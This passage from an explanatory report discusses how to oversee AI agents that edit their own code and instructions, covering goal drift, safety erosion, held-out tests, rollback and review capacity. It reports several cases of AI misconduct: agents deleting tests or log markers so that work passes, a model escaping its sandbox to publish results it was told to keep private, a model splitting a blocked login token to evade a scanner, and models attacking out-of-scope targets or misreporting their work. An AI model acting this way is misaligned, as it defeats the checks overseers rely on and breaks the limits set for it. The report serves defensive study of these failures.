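Levelling off may not be the general pattern, however. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of threats to such systems, describes work on an "Alignment Tipping Process" in which small losses add up until alignment suddenly collapses. In that case, a series of reassuring measurements would be little guide to the next update. The two patterns could also look identical over the first few rounds, which is as far as many evaluations go. One method in the survey by Pu and colleagues, called ReSI, had only one to three accepted rounds of safety improvement per model.

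Das and colleagues come closest to studying an agent that edits its own scaffold. Their agents act as personal assistants. After feedback on each of five ordinary tasks, an agent may change one part of itself, such as the instructions it always reads. The researchers then block further changes and give the agent five new tasks with privacy and safety limits. In one example, a useful change made after an earlier task leads the agent to disclose access details that the later task doesn't require. A paired agent that had not changed itself keeps those details private.

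The experiment covered 48 sequences of tasks and three models, including GPT 5.6 Luna. Agents that changed themselves failed some safety tests with every model and every kind of change. But the tasks were rewritten up to five times each to find cases in which the changed agent failed and the unchanged one didn't. The failures are therefore good evidence that harmless requests can produce a harmful lasting change, but their frequency doesn't show how common such failures are in ordinary use. They also don't show goal drift, because the agent still tries to fulfil each task's request while carrying over a habit that no longer fits.

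Surveys of the field reach a similar view. Gong and colleagues call it "intent drift" when successive updates shift an agent's priorities away from its intended goals, and say that existing observations alone don't establish it. Pu and colleagues say the work of Sahoo's group covers "a limited sequence of updates", and treat longer sequences of revised improvement procedures as an open question.

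### From these tests to an improvement loop

The agents in the trading, hospital and coding experiments couldn't change themselves or edit the goal in their system prompt, and researchers supplied the arguments against that goal. In an improvement loop, the model can change itself and its goal, which makes drift more likely, but no researchers argue against the goal, which makes drift less likely.

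A self-improvement loop puts less pressure on the agent's goal because nobody is arguing against it, but the agent's own work can still create pressure. If the agent leaves the comment "slow tests removed to keep the suite fast" in an early round, it may read that comment as the project's policy in a later one. Comments written by researchers were enough to shift coding agents away from their goals, but the experiment didn't test comments that an agent had left for itself.

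A self-improvement loop is riskier if the agent can edit the text that states its goal. Agents that could revise their own value statements did so within a few rounds, and the theorems on goal preservation apply only to an agent that foresees what such an edit will do. In the trading game, a model could recover because it could still read its original goal. An agent that has rewritten its instruction file can't do this unless someone kept a copy of the original.

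Whether an agent's goal drifts over a long run depends largely on what each round passes to the next. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) divides drift into two failures with different remedies. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from later prompts. In binding drift, the goal and the thing it concerns are both present, but the model fails to connect them, which becomes more likely as the text between them grows.

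A loop that starts each round in a fresh session and passes on only code and notes is vulnerable to commitment drift. Resending the instruction each round doesn't prevent this, because an open instruction leaves part of the goal for the agent to decide. If the agent decides in the first round that "better" means reliable bookings but doesn't write this down, it has to decide again in the next round and may choose speed. The app would then have no consistent direction, even though every round followed the instruction.

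A loop that passes on whole histories keeps that first decision in the agent's context, along with everything the agent did afterwards. Binding drift and copying become likely in such a loop, and the results on inherited drift apply most directly, especially if the volunteer switches to a better model halfway through and lets it continue from the old transcript. Most of the newer models failed to recover fully in at least one of the takeover tests. It is unknown whether they would also inherit drift from code and notes alone, because Menon and colleagues always passed on the full conversation.

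*Agent Drift* (2026), which is about groups of cooperating agents, argues that these agents are closer to modifying themselves than they appear. Agents that write to a shared memory and later read from it change the conditions of their own work, which the paper calls "implicit self-modification". The term describes the effect fairly, but an edit to the scaffold outlasts the session, unlike a shift within a conversation.

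The tests are also short compared with a night of unattended work. Ten runs of 30 quarters without lasting drift sound reassuring, but they amount to only 300 steps. If each step carries the same independent risk $p$, the highest value of $p$ that still has a 5% chance of producing no drift in 300 steps satisfies

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.01.$$

At that rate, about 86% of 200-round runs would drift at some point. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, and one step of trading isn't equivalent to one round of coding. The calculation shows only that finding no drift in runs of this length doesn't rule out frequent drift in a much longer loop.

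A more direct test would give agents a clear goal and no opposing arguments, and let them work for 200 rounds. Some agents could edit their instruction file and others couldn't, and within each group some would receive notes and others the full history. Every twenty rounds, the researchers would copy each agent, remove any conversation history from the copy, and give it the same set of decisions in which the original goal conflicts with an easier one. If only the agents with editable instructions changed their choices, self-modification would be the likely cause. If agents changed while they had the full history but returned to normal without it, the drift would be the temporary kind already seen in the trading game.

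## Which forms of oversight catch unintended changes

Although the volunteer can't study her agent for 200 rounds before she lets it work overnight, she can decide what it may edit, which conditions an edit must meet before the loop keeps it, and which old versions she can return to.

| Part of the loop | Check | What it can catch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A stated objective with limits and a stopping rule | Scope expansion and endless rounds | Anything the person forgot, and limits the agent ignores |
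| Start of each round | Fresh copies of the instruction and tests | Deleted tests and a rewritten goal | False evidence from code the agent can edit |
| Evaluation | Held-out tests | Gaming and lucky scores | Faults that no test covers |
| Retention | Review by people or models | Edits that look wrong | Harmful edits that look sensible |
| Stored versions | Lineage with rollback | Faults that someone discovers late | Effects outside the stored files |
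| New version of the agent | The same requests for old and new versions | Safety erosion, and some goal drift | Behaviour that the requests don't bring out |

### A bounded version of the instruction

An agent told to "improve the quality of this codebase", the kind of instruction Gricha repeated up to 200 times, has no way to tell when it has finished. If the volunteer's real complaint is that the booking page takes four seconds to load, she could write the following:

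| Line of the new instruction | Unwanted result it addresses | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Make the booking page load in under one second, as the median of ten loads. | Claude added monitoring and other "enterprise-level features" to Woolf's puzzle. | A timer outside the app |
| Bookings and logins must work as they do now, including when two people book the same evening. | Woolf's program got faster but computed the wrong digit sums. | Acceptance tests |
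| Edit only the booking page's files, not tests, settings or your own instructions. | The village hall agent deleted the slow test. | File permissions |
| Add no features or libraries, and no more than 150 lines. | Gricha's codebase quadrupled in size. | A script that counts lines and lists libraries |
| Keep existing comments and input checks. | GPT-5.1 removed comments, and another model deleted a function that validated input. | A reviewer who reads every deletion |
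| If the target needs anything else, stop and ask. | Agents guessed at missing facts. | File permissions, in part |
| Stop at the target or after five attempts, and report which. | GPT-4o kept "strengthening" code that was already secure. | A counter in the loop |

An agent can ignore any line of a prompt, so the third column matters more than the prompt's wording. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the UK's AI Security Institute told GPT-6 Astra in some simulated tests that anything not listed as in scope was off limits, and the model sometimes attacked unlisted targets anyway. Those tests ran without OpenAI's standard safeguards. A file permission still restricts an agent that ignores its instructions, as long as the agent can't escape the sandbox.

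Specific wording still helps. In *PRECEPT*, Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents, all running the same model, tasks that invite a known type of vulnerability. Without guidance, 27.5% of runs produced working code with that vulnerability. A one-line security reminder (25.3%) and a list of 218 published principles (24.2%) made no clear difference. Restating the relevant principle for the class of code lowered the rate to 16.7%, and guidance on what the particular task had to check lowered it to 6.9%. But only someone who already knows the weak spot can write guidance that specific, just as the volunteer can mention two people booking the same evening only because she knows it could happen.

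The stopping rule limits the damage from changes the other lines miss. At the assumed risk of 1% per round, an unguarded property has a 95% chance of surviving five rounds, compared with 13% for 200. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026), a guide to its agent Claude Code, recommends a measurable goal with an explicit cap, such as "stop after 5 tries". When the agent tries to stop, a second model checks whether the goal is met and sends the agent back to work if it isn't. Without a cap, an agent with an impossible target could continue until it found a way to fake the result.

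The limit on added lines covers a problem that tests tend to miss. *The coming loop* finds that models respond to a local failure by adding a local defence, so a looped program can seem more robust while it becomes harder to understand. It reports better results from looped work that converts a program into another programming language, where a machine can check the outcome, and from experiments whose code nobody needs to keep.

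### Copies that the agent cannot edit

Before each round, the loop can copy the instruction and the tests from a place the agent can't write to. After the round, it discards any changes to those copies and runs the original tests on the new code. Each time the agent deleted the test for simultaneous bookings, the loop would restore it.

Restoration seems to preserve a written disposition, since the groups in the experiment by Liang and colleagues became more alike once agents could carry forward edits to their value statements. It doesn't protect the evidence the tests rely on, such as the log markers that went missing in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The booking app's own log could be altered too, so the volunteer should time the page's loading from a separate browser.

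Some tests also need to change. If the volunteer agrees to a new booking form, an old test may fail because of that change, and the agent needs a way to propose a replacement test for her to approve.

Rolling back the agent's notes as well would remove bad habits, but it would also remove useful lessons. Guo and colleagues showed agents the security tests their code had failed, and the agents fixed 85.7% of the faults. In a new session, they introduced the same type of vulnerability in 26.7% of runs, almost exactly the rate for agents that had never seen the earlier failure. None had recorded the fix unprompted. When the researchers asked the agents to write a note, the rate fell to 15.0%. A loop that keeps such notes needs a way to choose which ones to keep.

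### Tests that play no part in the choice

PRECEPT, a system built by Guo and colleagues, maintains a library of security principles that the agent reads before every task. To judge a revision to the library, it runs the agent on the same tasks with and without the new wording. It keeps the revision only if the new wording makes code more secure in these fresh runs and the share of working code stays above a fixed floor. Without the floor, a revision could pass by making the agent write code that is secure but doesn't work, such as a booking page that avoids double-booking by refusing every request.

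With this library, the recurrence rate fell to 11.5%. On unfamiliar tasks from one benchmark, the share of working code that was secure rose from about 80% to between 97.1% and 98.5%. These results are strong, but the setting is narrow because the benchmark supplied security tests that most projects, including the village hall app, don't have.

A held-out test stops being held out once its results influence what the loop keeps. If twenty worthless edits each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, the probability that at least one passes is

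$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%.$$

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a method called REUSE that controls for this repeated use. In live experiments, REUSE cut false promotions (accepted changes that weren't real improvements) from up to 20.7% to zero.

They also require the grader to be independent. New tasks don't help much if the model that grades them has the same weaknesses as the one that guided the search. In one study they cite, a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while the model's accuracy on a hidden measure stayed the same.

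### What studies of self-improvement leave out

Chen, Zhu and Zheng wrote *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* mainly to count how often researchers test their claims. They coded the full text of 114 studies, 90 of which describe their own systems as recursively self-improving.

| What the study reports | How many do |
|---|---|
| Any evaluation beyond the development tasks, counted broadly | 90% of 90 |
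| Evaluation on tasks that played no part in selection | 60% of 90 |
| Independent evaluation of at least two reruns of the whole loop | 22% of 90 |
| A comparison of earlier and later improvement procedures, from the same start and with the same budget | 4 of the 26 that claim a better procedure |

In a random sample that a person coded independently, the second and third figures were lower, at 45% and 14%. The count covers only what papers report, so some researchers may have run tests they didn't describe.

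The comparison in the last row is a *swap test*, which checks whether version 40 of an agent is better than version 1 at improving agents. Researchers give both versions the same starting agent to improve and the same budget, then compare the two resulting agents on independent tests. Without the common start, version 40 may produce a better agent only because it inherited better code. A better final agent also doesn't show that the later version is better at improving agents, because a fixed procedure can produce a long series of gains.

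This audit concerned claims about performance, but the missing reruns matter for safety too. If a loop produced a harmful agent in one run out of five, a study with a single run would have an 80% chance of missing it. A swap test could also measure refusals in the two successors. If version 40's successor refused fewer harmful requests than the other, despite the same starting code, this would suggest that the editing procedure caused the difference rather than the state of the code.

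### How much people can review

A person who knows the project can recognise a bad edit that passes every test. The volunteer would probably object to the agent deleting the simultaneous-booking test, but only if she looked at the edit.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change that others can review before it joins the codebase.

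| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests in total | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests without human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total tripled, so roughly nine times as many had no human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved about twice as many without comment.

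The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and follow-up fixes did not jump. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that these measures miss unreported defects and code that becomes harder to maintain. An open instruction can be expected to cause these losses, since developers rarely reverse a change because it adds a needless layer of abstraction. The company gave developers unlimited use of AI tools, so its experience may not be typical.

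Public projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI, but the rate fell below 30% for contributors classed as "fleet operators". Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, so AI tools can't explain the whole gap.

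Reviewing AI code can also take more work per change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Some developers have stopped using human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the company StrongDM's instructions to its agents, which forbid people from reviewing code.

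At five minutes each, 200 overnight changes would take the volunteer almost 17 hours to read. She could instead have the loop hold for her review only those that touch bookings, logins, tests or the agent's own files. She would then check the changes where a mistake would do the most harm, but she would miss any harm from an edit that seemed unrelated to those areas.

### Models that review an agent's changes to itself

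*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that relies mainly on models for oversight. Its agent can rewrite its own tools, prompts and core code. One copy, called Hope, has been running since February 2026. People can suggest improvements, but Hope decides which to pursue. This is closer to an open instruction than the score-driven systems are, because reviewers decide which edits survive without using a benchmark score.

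A change to Hope's own code goes through these steps:

1. A program runs fixed checks, for example on the version number and the size of the code.
2. It computes a fingerprint of the proposed change, a short code that differs if the change does.
3. Several models review the change against a "constitution", a file of principles that the agent always reads and can't replace wholesale. The change can't pass if too few reviews come back.
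4. In "max" mode, another reviewer considers the effect on the whole codebase. In "low" mode, the system skips this step.
5. The program computes the fingerprint again and cancels the change if anything altered during the review.

The owner chooses the mode. The agent cannot control the spending limit, and the supervising program handles the emergency stop before the agent sees the message. The agent can, however, choose which model it runs on, and changing that one line of configuration could change what it refuses to do. The system therefore treats a change of model as a configuration change and keeps an audit record of it.

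By 6 August 2026, Hope had made 1,522 reviewed attempts to edit itself and 1,085 commits (saved changes). The recent block rate was 63.5%. At that rate, only about 556 of the attempts would have passed, so either reviewers blocked fewer edits earlier or some commits weren't among those attempts. The block rate shows that reviewers don't simply approve every edit, but not whether they blocked the right ones, and the paper gives no count of harmful edits that got through. Planting known bad edits and counting how many the panel rejects would give a better measure.

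Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that language-model reviewers "can share blind spots with the agent". Suppose any one of three reviewers can block an edit, and each independently misses 10% of harmful edits. Only 0.1% of harmful edits then get past all three. But if none of them recognises a kind of edit that makes up 5% of the harmful ones, at least 5% get through, however many similar reviewers are added.

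Anthropic recommends a reviewer with fresh context, so that the main agent's reasoning doesn't influence the review. Two models with similar training may still make the same mistake, such as approving the edit that removed the Darwin Gödel Machine's log markers. Programs that check fixed rules and people who know the project are likely to make different mistakes.

Razzhigaev and colleagues report no case in which the agent resisted shutdown during its 161-day deployment. That is reassuring about this one deployment, but they don't report comparing refusals or other safety behaviour between early and late versions of the agent.

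### Going back to an earlier version

If the volunteer discovers in the morning that the hall is double-booked, she can use a record of all 200 versions to find the round that introduced the fault. She tests version 100, then version 50 if the fault is present or version 150 if it isn't, and keeps halving the range. This takes at most eight tests, provided the fault stayed in every later version.

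Restoring the last good version repairs the app, but Gong and colleagues warn that removing the original source of a problem may not remove its effects on later material. For example, if the agent wrote a note about its new booking method, restoring only the code would leave the note in place, and the next round could repeat the mistake. The lineage therefore has to include notes, saved tools and instructions.

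More rounds of improvement don't necessarily repair a fault either, as with the inherited instruction to skip certificate checks. Pu and colleagues note that there is little evidence of systems being repaired and then continuing to improve safely. They also warn that if an agent can edit its own rollback procedure, a later change could weaken that procedure.

Rollback can restore only what the system saved. During one task, Hope's system nearly lost a whole folder of uncommitted changes, but a separate rescue mechanism prevented the loss. Rollback also can't recall an email sent to tell a member that her booking was cancelled.

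### The same requests for old and new versions

To check for safety erosion, someone has to give the old and new agents the same harmful requests, and the number of requests determines how small a change they can detect. If the two versions refuse with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ independent requests each, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

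Twenty requests would have been enough to detect the 45-point fall that Shao and colleagues found after an agent saved bug-fixing notes. A fall from 99% to 97% is much harder to detect. With 100 requests per version, the standard error of the difference is about two percentage points, as large as the fall, and with 1,000 it is about 0.6 points.

It also matters which earlier version a candidate is compared with. A loop that accepts any agent that scores within two points of its parent could lose 40 points over 20 rounds without breaking its rule. Comparing every candidate with the first version as well would prevent this.

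The volunteer can use the same method to look for goal drift. For example, they could ask each version to speed up a page when the quickest solution weakens the booking check. A change in the answers would be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't by itself show that the agent had adopted a new goal.

### When a deployed model ignores its limits

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes failures that existing tests had missed. In one internal evaluation, OpenAI told a model built for very long runs to post its results only to Slack. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then opened a public pull request. OpenAI quickly closed the request, but other participants had already seen the method and used it.

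Publishing the results was scope expansion, because it served the task in a way the person had ruled out. Goal drift is a poor explanation, because two written instructions conflicted. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, which is closer to drift, though it gives no figures. Training the model to remember instructions helped it stay aligned for longer.

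In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token. The model split the token into two pieces and rejoined them while its program was running. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a check on single actions would have missed their combined purpose. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can stop it and alert the user.

When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. One missed action was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop, which did no damage only because it timed out. The replays are limited evidence because OpenAI gives no counts and the model didn't necessarily repeat its original behaviour. OpenAI later restored limited access.

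OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because the model fell short on staying within scope. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorisation, or on telling users what work it had done. The shortcoming in telling users about its work undermines any review that relies on the agent's own summary.

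Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had improved at avoiding "model laziness", where a model stops before it has finished. Training a model to push through obstacles may make it less likely to stop and ask. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI plans to investigate the cause of the deception and continue with the same base model, using training that rewards the correct behaviour.

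On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, the kind of structured, evidence-backed argument about risk used in other safety-critical industries. The initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigations. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

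By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had introduced safety cases. A model now needs one safety review to move from research to internal use and another before public release. OpenAI considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the containment. Its own staff still make most of these judgements, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

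These reviews follow a model from one stage to the next, but a self-modifying agent can change within a stage. The volunteer's agent could pass a review and have different instructions a day later, so a safety case for it would also have to cover the process that accepts its edits.
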